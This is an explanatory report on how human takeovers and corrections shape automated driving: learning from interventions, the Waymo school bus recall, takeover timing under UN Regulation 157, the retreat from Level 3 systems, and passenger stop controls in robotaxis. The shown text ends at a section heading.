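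Kelly and colleagues compared a human-gated version of DAgger with standard DAgger and behavioural cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave around. Each method started with 10,000 examples of human driving and gained as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, behavioural cloning led to one collision and six road departures, DAgger to one of each, and the human-gated version to none. Judging by the published rates, the car drove only about a kilometre with each method, so Kelly and colleagues were right to treat the result as a reason for further tests.

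The researchers also used the takeovers to set a threshold for the software's doubt, which they measured by how much several networks disagreed. They set the threshold at the average doubt recorded at the last quarter of the human interventions. In simulation, the trained model had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when its starting doubt was above the threshold as when it was below. A company could use such data to choose when a car should ask for help, although the threshold would miss errors that the software made with confidence and people also missed.

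The method suits a supervising driver better than a remote assistant. Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where the human cannot quickly recognise danger and react, which makes it unsuitable for most questions sent to a remote centre. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) instead has the system decide when the expert should step in, based on novelty and risk.

### Learning from takeovers in 2025 and 2026

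These early papers established the main loop. More recently, researchers have applied it to models that plan a path from camera images, and have tried to help the models learn more from each takeover.

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines DAgger with preference learning. The model first learns to copy the expert's actions during takeovers. Further training raises the probability of the expert's action relative to the one the model would have chosen. After one round, the combination raised the driving score (which rewards completing a route and penalises infractions) by 4.0 points, compared with 1.8 for DAgger alone and 1.6 for preference learning alone.

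*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the second before a takeover. There is no expert steering to copy yet, so the model learns to produce a suitable verbal instruction, such as to stop now to avoid a collision. The model bases its driving on these instructions. In the first round, adding this step increased the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

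Ren and colleagues had real human takeovers, many of which came late. They therefore shifted each human correction earlier by between half a second and two and a half seconds:

new path at time t = recorded position at (t + Δ) − recorded position at Δ

Here Δ is the shift, and the subtraction makes the new path start from the car's current position. For the sanitation worker, this produced an earlier swerve to the left. In two other cases, some shifted paths ran off the drivable road, so the researchers added the model's own plans and random variations of them as candidates. A second model scored all the candidates. The best one replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scored higher by a set margin.

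| Method | Who took over | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A rule-based program | 220 simulated routes | Driving score 61.82; 25.35% of routes completed on time without violations | 71.39; 40.83% |
| Gao and colleagues | The same program | The same benchmark | 84.79; 64.84% | 89.72; 73.73% |
| Ren and colleagues | People on public roads | 587 scenes rebuilt from real takeovers | 70.87% of scenes passed | 81.60% |

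The two simulated studies started from different models, so the sizes of their gains are not directly comparable. In both, the "expert" was a program with perfect information about the simulated world. It detected every pedestrian and was not subject to boredom, so it is a poor stand-in for a person supervising a car.

Ren and colleagues provide stronger evidence about human corrections, although they report no road test of the updated model. The updated model passed 479 of the 587 scenes, up from 416. It still passed only 25 of the 49 scenes in which the car had to get around an obstacle despite oncoming traffic.

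Learning from takeovers may do little to help a model that misclassifies an object. Ren and colleagues retrained only the part of the model that plans and selects paths, leaving perception unchanged, so the model could learn to steer further from a badly recognised object but not to recognise it better. Liu and colleagues' model stopped improving after four rounds, which they attributed to gaps in the base model, such as detecting traffic lights without explicitly recognising their colour.

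### How human corrections can mislead

Ren and colleagues also tried simply training the model to copy what the driver did in the same takeovers. That model passed 442 scenes, more than the original 416 but well short of 479. In the 245 scenes where another vehicle cut in, copying slightly reduced the number of passes, from 213 to 208.

Suppose the software makes 100 errors over 10,000 miles, and the supervising driver catches 90 of them but also takes over 60 times when the software's plan was fine. The log then contains 150 interventions, 40% of which are false alarms. The 10 errors the driver missed look like good driving in the log because nobody intervened.

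Unnecessary interventions can train the car to avoid reasonable manoeuvres. A nervous driver might brake whenever the car merges into a small but safe gap, and a model trained on those logs could wait on the ramp for a larger gap that may never come. Necessary interventions can also train the wrong behaviour, because a model trained on a driver's last-moment braking may learn to brake late.

The 10 missed errors may be worse, because a driver who doesn't intervene hasn't necessarily approved of what the car did. The driver may have missed the mistake, or ignored it because no one was nearby. Ren and colleagues use ordinary driving without a takeover as a positive example, which is practical with millions of frames but risks teaching the software to repeat uncorrected mistakes. In a driverless car, there may be nobody to object. NHTSA began its school bus investigation after a television station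 showed a Waymo car driving around a bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely, given the fleet's mileage.

Engineers also cannot tell from a log what would have happened without the intervention. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb, the pedestrian may have been waiting all along or may have stepped back because the car slowed. Engineers can replay the scene without the braking, but in the simulator that Ren and colleagues used, surrounding traffic follows its recorded path. In such a replay, a pedestrian who stepped back in the recording would do so even if the car did not slow.

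A remote worker's mistake can also become a wrong label if a company trains on the answers without checking them. The mistaken "No" of 12 January 2026, for example, would label the school bus's signals as inactive. One wrong answer among thousands would probably do little harm, but if glare regularly fooled the staff, training on their answers would teach the whole fleet the same mistake. A later reviewer is better placed than the worker to catch the error, because the rest of the recording may show the stop arms folding in.

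Training on more corrections does not always improve a model, even when the corrections are right, because a model that trains mostly on emergencies can get worse at ordinary driving. Gao and colleagues got their best results when takeover-related examples made up 20% of the training samples and the rest came from the original data, and their worst when they used takeover-related examples alone.

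### The school bus recall and what followed

Waymo's December 2025 recall shows both the speed and the risks of changing software across a whole fleet. The recall stemmed from a forecasting error, introduced in the 20 August software release, that made cars keep driving to avoid blocking a school bus. Waymo's aim of not delaying priority vehicles was sensible, given complaints about blocked ambulances.

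The recall covered software from that release through the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the updates in place by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers at this task. His statement included no school bus figures to support the comparison.

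Austin's school district reported five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. By 1 December the district had counted 20 since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Talk1370 mentions further violations in December and January, before the one on 25 March 2026.

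NHTSA's November 2026 query into the recall covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency noted that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The update may have helped even though Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. The period after it was longer than the period before, and people in Austin were by then watching for Waymo cars, both of which could raise the number of reported incidents. The later incidents may also have had causes that correcting one forecast would not fix. On 12 January, for example, the car drove on because of the remote worker's wrong answer as well as the forecasting error. NHTSA has asked what caused the later incidents, and the answer should show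 how much the update achieved.

Waymo's record since March is encouraging but incomplete. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The Austin district had asked for a cruder correction. It wanted Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee compliance. Waymo refused. The restriction would have taken away more than eight hours of service on a school day, but it would have protected children while engineers were still looking for the cause, regardless of which part of the software was at fault.

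Waymo has since filed other fleet-wide recalls. In May 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described cars that, on faster roads, might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. All the affected cars had already received an interim remedy. A recall filed on 2 July concerned cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Engineers would need to correct perception to fix the first cause and planning to fix the second. California's freeway ban followed four months later.

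### Why California stopped counting disengagements

For years, the best-known public measure of human correction was the disengagement report. California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every time the automated mode was switched off, including routine and precautionary cases. Journalists and investors could then rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The state's 2026 rules drop this requirement. The California DMV said that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver takes over because of a malfunction or degradation that keeps the ADS from doing its part of the driving reliably. Industry commenters had asked for the change, arguing that the old rule could lead to burdensome reports of harmless events.

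They had an interest in reporting less, but their criticism was sound. The old count gave a company a reason to discourage cautious takeovers, which is the last thing a test programme should do. The invented driver from earlier shows how far the number could mislead:

interventions per mile = (errors × share caught + unnecessary takeovers) / miles

Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 miles. The driver catches 90 of them and takes over unnecessarily 60 times, for a total of 150 interventions. A year later, the software makes the same 100 errors, but the driver has come to trust it and now catches only 60, with 15 unnecessary takeovers. Uncaught errors have risen from 10 to 40, even though the drop to 75 interventions looks like progress.

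Uber's crash in Tempe is an extreme example, because the drive would have looked perfect in a disengagement count until the last moment.

A falling correction rate is still useful within a company that keeps the roads, weather, drivers and instructions much the same, because it can show that the software is handling common problems better. It is much weaker evidence about rare problems. If a fleet drives 30,000 miles without a serious failure, then by a standard statistical rule the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 divided by the miles driven, or one failure per 10,000 miles. The fleet would need to drive 3 million miles without a serious failure to support a limit of one per million.

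The new measure may not capture every correction. If a car confidently misreads a school bus's signals and a test driver brakes in time, it is unclear whether the company must report it, because the car may not have malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The rule also produces no data on cars without a test driver. The nearest equivalent for those cars would be how often remote staff change a car's plan, which the companies have not made public.

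Replaying the same scenes with old and new software avoids some of these problems, because the roads and the driver's patience are the same in both runs. Ren and colleagues did this with their 587 scenes. A regulator could ask a company to replay, with both versions, every encounter its cars have had with a school bus, including those where the car passed the bus and nobody objected.

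## Handing control to a person at the wheel

A person at the wheel makes many of the corrections that engineers learn from, and can act within seconds without a network connection. That person is either a supervising driver (Level 2), who has to notice the software's errors without any prompt, or a fallback user (Level 3), who responds to a request from the automated driving system (ADS).

Suppose a car on a motorway is approaching a broken-down lorry, and the software has mistaken the lorry for an overhead sign, so it does not sound an alarm. A supervising driver who is watching can still brake. A fallback user who is answering email, as the role permits, will probably not look up in time. If the software recognises the lorry but finds no way past it, the car can request help, and either person can respond.

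A Level 3 system therefore has to detect its own limits. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive on motorways while the driver does something else, makes it a condition of approval that the system recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control. This rule is demanding because software can assign high confidence to a wrong judgement.

### From the alert to stable driving

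A takeover begins with an alert and ends when the person is driving steadily. Suppose the fallback user is reading on a tablet when the alert sounds:

| Stage | What the person does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notices a sound, light or vibration | Time until the eyes first move |
| Looking up | Turns from the tablet to the road | Time until the eyes reach the road |
| Hands and feet | Puts the tablet down, takes the wheel and finds the pedals | Time until the hands are on the wheel |
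| Understanding the scene | Finds the other vehicles and the reason for the alert | Mirror checks, which are indirect evidence |
| Choosing an action | Decides to brake, steer or simply carry on | Nothing directly |
| Regaining stable control | Brakes or steers, then settles in a lane | Acceleration, lane position and crashes |

The stages can overlap. A hand can be on its way to the wheel while the eyes are still searching the road.

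Most studies report a single number, the takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the time from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. It does not measure how well the person drives afterwards.

### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies that reported a total of 520 average takeover times. Participants had their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and many had only about 20 participants. The researchers compared conditions within each study, then compared the studies with one another, and then combined both kinds of evidence in one statistical model.

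All three methods gave the same main results. People took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. A sound or vibration produced faster takeovers than a purely visual alert or no alert. Age had no consistent effect.

The average times vary widely because participants were asked to do different things. In an experiment by De Winter, Stanton and others, which Zhang and colleagues cite, participants braked when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. Politis and others gave participants a 60-second countdown, and they took 19.8 seconds on average, presumably because they had more time and not because they were slower to react.

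The time budget is the time between the alert and the point at which the automation can no longer cope, such as a collision with a stationary car. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 studies in 2017 and gave the average takeover time for the four most common budgets. The last two columns work out what would be left at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second):

| Time budget (seconds) | Average takeover time (seconds) | Time left (seconds) | Distance left at 130 km/h (metres) |
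|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 | 67 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 70 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 | 120 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 | 143 |

Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop a car from 130 km/h in about 81 metres. The average driver with a budget of three or four seconds would therefore hit a stationary obstacle unless they steered around it, even though they reacted faster than drivers with longer budgets. Six seconds would be enough for the average driver to stop, but would leave little margin for a slow one.

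Many experiments use much the same emergency, with two crashed vehicles blocking the participant's lane. In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018) fitted equations to 753 such takeovers from six simulator experiments to predict how people would perform. They then tested the equations on 729 takeovers from five other experiments, run mostly by unrelated researchers. The equations predicted takeover time, time to collision and the probability of a crash accurately, but braking only moderately well.

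Time budget, traffic density and previous practice had strong effects in these experiments. The person's activity before the alert explained little, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' findings on handheld devices and visual tasks. Their analysis is probably the better guide here, because its 129 varied experiments cover more kinds of distraction than these six similar ones.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies of Levels 2 and 3, reports that takeover times were about 65% shorter with an alert and about 15% shorter with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. Supervising drivers often get no alert, and if the 65% figure holds outside the simulator, a driver without one needs nearly three times as long to take over as a driver with one.

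Averages are a poor basis for a safety limit because the drivers most likely to crash are those who are slow to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions are outliers. Takeover times in the meta-analysis also varied more in conditions where the average was longer.

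As an invented example, suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one person in 90 would then miss a ten-second deadline. If a more absorbing task raised the average to 5 seconds and the standard deviation to 4, about one in 11 would miss it, roughly eight times as many.

### Why a quick hand on the wheel proves little

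Researchers who measure only takeover time can't tell whether a driver was ready to drive safely. A person can grab the wheel by reflex, but to drive safely they also have to find out what is beside and behind the car, and they may have been reading for 20 minutes. Suppose the car asks for help because a lane is closed ahead. The driver takes the wheel after a second and a half, which is an excellent takeover time, but immediately steers left into a van that was already alongside.

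Radlmayr and Bengler reviewed 11 studies in 2015 and found that people with longer time budgets took over later but drove better afterwards. They considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. Walch and others discussed 17 studies and thought ten seconds adequate, though they added that the driver's state and the circumstances also matter. Neither number is fixed, and both come mostly from experiments with people who were awake and sober.

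In the review of 51 studies, higher traffic volumes are associated with shorter takeover times, even though heavier traffic should make a takeover harder by giving the driver more vehicles to find. This may be because drivers in heavy traffic feel more pressure to act and check less before they do. Engineers who tune an alert only to get hands on the wheel sooner could also encourage drivers to check less before acting.

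A slow takeover doesn't always mean the driver was unable to respond faster. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on the difference between a driver's ability to take over and their motivation to do so. A driver who finishes a sentence before looking up may be able to respond in two seconds. A louder alarm would help that driver, but would do little for one who looks up promptly and cannot work out why the car has requested a takeover.

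### The ten seconds in Regulation 157

Regulation 157 applies on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a car that keeps travelling at 130 km/h, the stages work out like this:

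| Time since the request | Distance covered | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | Show a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and shut off films and other entertainment on its screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 144 metres | Strengthen the warning and add something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 361 metres | Begin to stop by itself, with hazard lights on, if the driver has not responded |
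| About 19 seconds | 524 metres | Be stationary, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. It needs another 163 metres to stop at the gentle braking rate that the regulation sets as a normal limit.

The car keeps driving during those ten seconds. The stop that follows, which Regulation 157 calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, should bring the car to rest in the place that reduces risk the most, such as a hard shoulder. The car then switches the ADS off and must not move again without manual input. The driver cannot switch the ADS back on until they restart the car, which should discourage drivers from using the automatic stop as a convenience.

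For a foreseeable event, such as the car's motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unforeseen event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the request has to come as soon as the car detects the problem, which may be much closer than 361 metres. The regulation sensibly requires the ADS to do any emergency braking or steering itself in that case, since the person may have been watching a film a second earlier.

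Serious failures are harder to provide for. If the vehicle loses power or the ADS has a severe fault, the ADS may start the stop immediately, and the regulation accepts that it may no longer meet all the other requirements. The driver is most useful then but has the least time to respond. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* calls this the handover problem, because the car must keep driving safely for several seconds in conditions that have already caused it trouble. FleetPoint, a trade publication, gives little evidence for its account of why carmakers doubt Level 3, but the engineering difficulty is real.

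### Checking that somebody is there

A takeover request works only if someone is in the driver's seat to respond. Under Regulation 157, the car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check at least two kinds of evidence that the driver is available, such as blinking, eye closure, deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If each hasn't shown the driver to be available within the past 30 seconds, the car gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

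Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the last check, and the carmaker has used the full time allowed for each step. The car could take 30 seconds to detect the problem, 15 seconds to try to wake the driver, another 10 seconds before it began to stop, and 9 seconds to stop. In those 64 seconds, it would travel about 2.1 kilometres from an initial speed of 130 km/h. The ADS is driving throughout, so this is much less dangerous than falling asleep at Level 2, but the driver would not be ready to take over if something failed.

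Supervising drivers need closer monitoring because they are the only ones checking the software. Some older driver-assistance systems judged attention by sensing small pulls on the steering wheel, according to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*. This is a weak test because a weight hung from the wheel can produce the same signal, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while watching a phone.

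A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better. The separate UN rules for supervised systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), have been in force since September 2024. They allow hands-free motorway driving with constant monitoring of the driver, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). But a camera detects only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a lorry while thinking about work. China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026) calls Level 3 "eyes-off, mind-on" driving, but no sensor in the car can confirm that the driver's mind is on the road.

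### How a driver overrides the car

A driver may want to take over without being asked, perhaps to avoid something that the software has missed. Regulation 157 gives each control a different effect:

| Driver's action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pressing the off switch | Turns the ADS off, if the car can tell that the driver has hold of the steering |
| Steering firmly, with hands on the wheel | Overrides the steering and turns the ADS off |
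| Braking harder than the ADS | Slows the car and triggers a takeover request; also turns the ADS off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Accelerating | May speed the car up within the regulation's safety limits; also triggers a request, and turns the ADS off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Using the indicator | Triggers a takeover request |
| Taking hold of the wheel after a request | Turns the ADS off, if the car confirms that the driver is attentive |

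Under the brake rule, a driver who presses the pedal gets the braking, and the ADS keeps steering until someone takes the wheel. If braking turned off the whole system, a startled driver might stamp on the pedal with both hands still on a laptop, and the car would slow down with nobody steering it.

Each carmaker chooses the force and duration needed for a steering override, justifies them to the body that tests the car, and must vary them with signs of the driver's attention. Presumably a driver who is looking at the road can override with a lighter pull than one who is looking at a phone. If the threshold is too low, an accidental knock from the driver's knee would override the steering at 130 km/h. If it is too high, it could delay a driver who has a weak grip or a good reason to take over. The off switch also needs protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press.

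A driver counts as attentive here if they are looking mainly at the road, are checking the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. This improves on a rule that checked only for hands on the wheel, but it still cannot confirm that the driver has noticed a van alongside.

The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but its detailed rules allow exceptions. If the ADS detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or block that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

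Blocking can stop a person who has just looked up from swerving without checking. But the ADS judges the danger from its own perception, which may be what the driver is trying to correct. If the software has registered a phantom car in the next lane, it could resist a swerve that would have prevented a crash. Shared control has the same weakness when a remote person uses it. Blocking probably prevents more crashes than it causes at the moment of a takeover, when the driver knows least about the surroundings. It is harder to justify when the driver has been watching the road for a minute, so it would make sense for carmakers to consider the driver's recent gaze here too.

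Once the ADS is off, the car must not automatically switch to a lower level of continuous assistance. Otherwise, a driver who felt the wheel still moving could assume that the car was driving itself, when it had switched to a system that needs constant supervision. The car may phase out its steering support, and emergency braking stays on.

### New rules in 2026 and 2027

Regulation 157 covers one kind of motorway system. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems reached its final drafting in 2026. According to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the responsible working party sent the text forward for a vote planned for June. The regulation relies more on the carmaker's safety management, a documented safety argument and monitoring of cars on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation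 Document for the ADS Regulations* lists interactions between the driving system and its users among the subjects it explains.

A safety argument can account for how attentive the person is before a takeover. Ten seconds may be plenty for someone glancing at a map and far too little for someone dozing, and a carmaker could show evidence for each case. But outsiders would need access to that evidence to check the argument, whereas they can check a ten-second rule with a stopwatch.

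China has chosen mandatory standards. By the start of September, it had published the final text of GB 44721-2026, which covers Levels 3 and 4, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). City News Service says the standard will take effect in July 2027, six months after a separate one for supervised systems.

Under Chinese rules of June 2025, the carmaker bears the main responsibility for a crash while a Level 3 system is active, but drivers are liable if they fail to respond to a takeover request, according to City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*. Liability is less clear if a driver responds after eight seconds and crashes in the ninth. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must store data on the exchanges between the ADS and the driver. These data could establish when each of them acted,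 but would be less useful for deciding whether the driver had a fair chance to understand the scene.

### Cars that let drivers look away

Very few people can use any of this. The carmakers that sold the best-known Level 3 systems have withdrawn them from their new flagships, and the Chinese ones have been running pilots:

| System | Where the driver could look away | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
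| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Approved German motorways, up to 95 km/h; parts of California and Nevada, up to 40 mph in clear daylight | Dropped from the updated S-Class and EQS |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Mainly German motorways, under narrow conditions | Dropped with the 2026 update of the 7 Series |
| BAIC Arcfox Alpha S (L3 edition) | Designated expressways in Beijing, up to 80 km/h | Official pilot; not on sale to ordinary buyers in February |
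| Changan's approved saloon | Congested roads in Chongqing, up to 50 km/h | Official pilot; not on sale to ordinary buyers in February |
| BYD test cars | Test roads, up to 120 km/h | Testing in December |

Mercedes was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, in December 2021, and sold Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. In the United States, where it was the only Level 3 system available, drivers bought the hardware and then paid $2,500 a year, Jacobs reported in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Drive Pilot's removal therefore seems to have left American buyers of new cars without a Level 3 system. In November, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described both Mercedes and BMW as having left Level 3 for the time being.

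The reasons were mostly commercial. S&P Global puts the feature's price at €6,000 to €7,000. Until its speed limit rose, it worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h, and it often switched itself off. BMW's head of development said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis had shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025. National law was another obstacle. A country has to adopt the UN rules before drivers can use such a system there, and only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had done so for speeds up to 130 km/h.

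Mercedes may return to Level 3. Motor1's *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* reports that the company intends to go straight to Level 4, which its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, expects in its production cars only after 2030. Auto.cz's fuller account reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h, and that its head of driver assistance said in June that the company was not giving up on Level 3. The system has no release date.

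Drivers in China's official pilots may look away but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the belt, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. The approved models are eligible for official Level 3 licence plates instead of testing licences, but a Changan executive said in February, in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*, that only the organisations running the trials could drive them. Members of the public could book a ride. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that by December BYD had permission to test at much higher speeds, though a test permit does not allow a car to be sold to the public.

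### Is an inattentive backup worth having?

Supporters of keeping a person at the wheel usually argue that people can deal with things that software cannot, and that two checks are better than one. Critics usually argue that people watch the software less closely as it gets better, which can be true even if the supporters are right.

It is easy to find examples of drivers who stopped watching, such as Uber's operator in Tempe, but hard to estimate from them how often this happens. In October 2025, a Changan car in assisted-driving mode failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, and the crash killed a family of three. City News Service reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and that the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes. The late takeovers in Ren and colleagues'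 logs may be a milder sign of the same problem.

Crashes show that inattention can kill, but nobody investigates the journeys on which an inattentive driver got home safely. A simple formula is more useful for working out when inattention cancels the benefit of better software:

uncaught errors = software errors × (1 − share the driver catches)

The careful driver in the earlier example catches 90 of the software's 100 errors and misses ten. An update halves the errors to 50, but the driver comes to trust the car and now catches only 70% of them, missing 15. The car has become more dangerous even though its software has improved. To keep the number of missed errors at ten or below, the driver would have to catch at least 80%.

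If the update had cut the errors to ten, the driver could have missed all of them and the result would have been no worse than before. The danger arises when the software is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention, but still makes too many errors to drive unsupervised.

But a driver who half watches the road is still worth having at that stage, provided they don't cause many new errors by intervening needlessly. If the driver catches 70% of 50 errors, 15 get through, whereas all 50 would with nobody at the wheel. The formula is a poor argument for removing the driver, but a good one against a company releasing weaker software on the assumption that the driver will go on catching 90% of its mistakes.

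Drivers of reliable cars will probably respond more slowly than the published averages. The takeover studies found that people respond faster when they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment, sometimes only minutes before, but a reliable car might need its driver only once in several months. Simulator participants also expect something to happen. Making the car more reliable would not speed up drivers' responses, because they would get even less practice. A carmaker could give drivers occasional practice requests on quiet stretches of road, though too many would teach them to ignore the alarm.

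A human backup makes most sense at Level 3 when the car can foresee the handover and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. A driver who misses the request before a motorway exit ends up on the hard shoulder, which is inconvenient and carries some risk but is far better than a crash. In these cases, the driver is needed mainly to continue the journey. A supervising driver has a more important job and less help, because automatic emergency braking may be the only remaining safeguard if they miss an error.

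Carmakers are nonetheless moving towards systems that drivers must supervise. Mercedes is replacing Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights in cities. Selected owners in California were due to get it in December 2026, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. It is useful on far more journeys than Drive Pilot was, and S&P Global notes that it leaves liability with the driver. Drive Pilot owners could read in slow motorway traffic until the car asked them to take over, whereas owners of the new system have to notice for themselves that the car has missed a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, perhaps two seconds before it hits them.

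## What controls passengers have in a driverless car

A passenger in a robotaxi has no duty to watch the road, but may still notice that the car has made a mistake, or may need to get out for a reason unrelated to the driving. The controls available to passengers differ mainly in how much they leave to the automated driving system (ADS). A company could design each one differently, but this is the usual division:

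| Passenger's input | Who chooses the time and place | Whether the ADS may delay or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Change the destination | The passenger chooses where the trip ends; the ADS chooses the route and the exact kerb | It can refuse a place outside its operational design domain |
| Call support | The passenger chooses when to call; the worker decides what to propose | It can delay or reject the worker's advice |
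| Ask to pull over | The passenger chooses when to ask; the ADS chooses where to stop | It can delay until it finds a suitable place |
| Demand an immediate stop | The passenger chooses when; the ADS controls the braking, so the place depends on the speed | Only briefly, for example to clear a railway crossing |
| Choose a manoeuvre | The passenger chooses the action; the ADS chooses the moment and the path | It can delay or refuse a manoeuvre that it judges unsafe |
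| Steer or brake | The passenger chooses both | Only if the design lets it block or ignore the controls |

Suppose a passenger sees that the car is about to drive past a stopped school bus. Changing the destination would not help, a support worker would probably answer too late, and the car could still pass the bus before completing a request to pull over. Only the last three controls in the table could stop the car in time, though the passenger might not manage to use them.

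The industry distinguished emergency controls from ordinary ones early on. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) gives three examples of why a passenger might need the car to stop at once: a fire in the cabin, a threat of violence from another passenger, and a hazard outside. A car with a fire on board should stop quickly and let people out, but if the hazard is a hostile crowd outside, stopping may be the worst response.

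The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* recommends that every fleet-managed Level 4 or 5 passenger vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. According to WardsAuto, the stop brings the vehicle to a controlled halt, after which the company's staff may restart it, and the call connects the passenger to those staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over. The call lets the passenger explain what is wrong, but unlike the stop, it requires somebody to be free to answer. A car with only a call button would still follow the recommendation.

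ANSI (2020), the American standards institute, adds that the emergency functions should be noticeably different from route changes. The consortium's director compared them to the stop and call buttons in a lift, whose riders understand that they do not control it but can stop it and ask for help. The comparison explains the passenger's role well, but it is less useful for deciding where to stop, because a stopped car, unlike a lift, may have another vehicle behind it.

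### Riding with Waymo, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo's riders have the first three controls in the table. They can change the destination during a trip, contact support, or use a "pull over" button, which makes the car look for somewhere to stop. In Waymo's Jaguar cars, a rider gets out by pulling the inside door handle twice.

Those cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, but Waymo does not let riders sit behind them. Grabbing the wheel probably would not give a frightened rider immediate control anyway. The police officer at the Austin shooting needed nearly a minute to get the car moving, even with help from Waymo's specialists.

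Zoox has built a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so every input that affects its driving has to go through the software or a support worker. Nobody can grab the controls by accident or out of malice, but a police officer at the scene also could not get in and drive the vehicle away.

Riders who call support may get more help from Tesla than from the other two companies, because Tesla's remote operators can control the door locks and sometimes drive the car. A rider could ask for things that no button in the cabin provides, but only if an operator answers and agrees. This adds more to the operator's authority than to the rider's.

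### A stop request from button to exit

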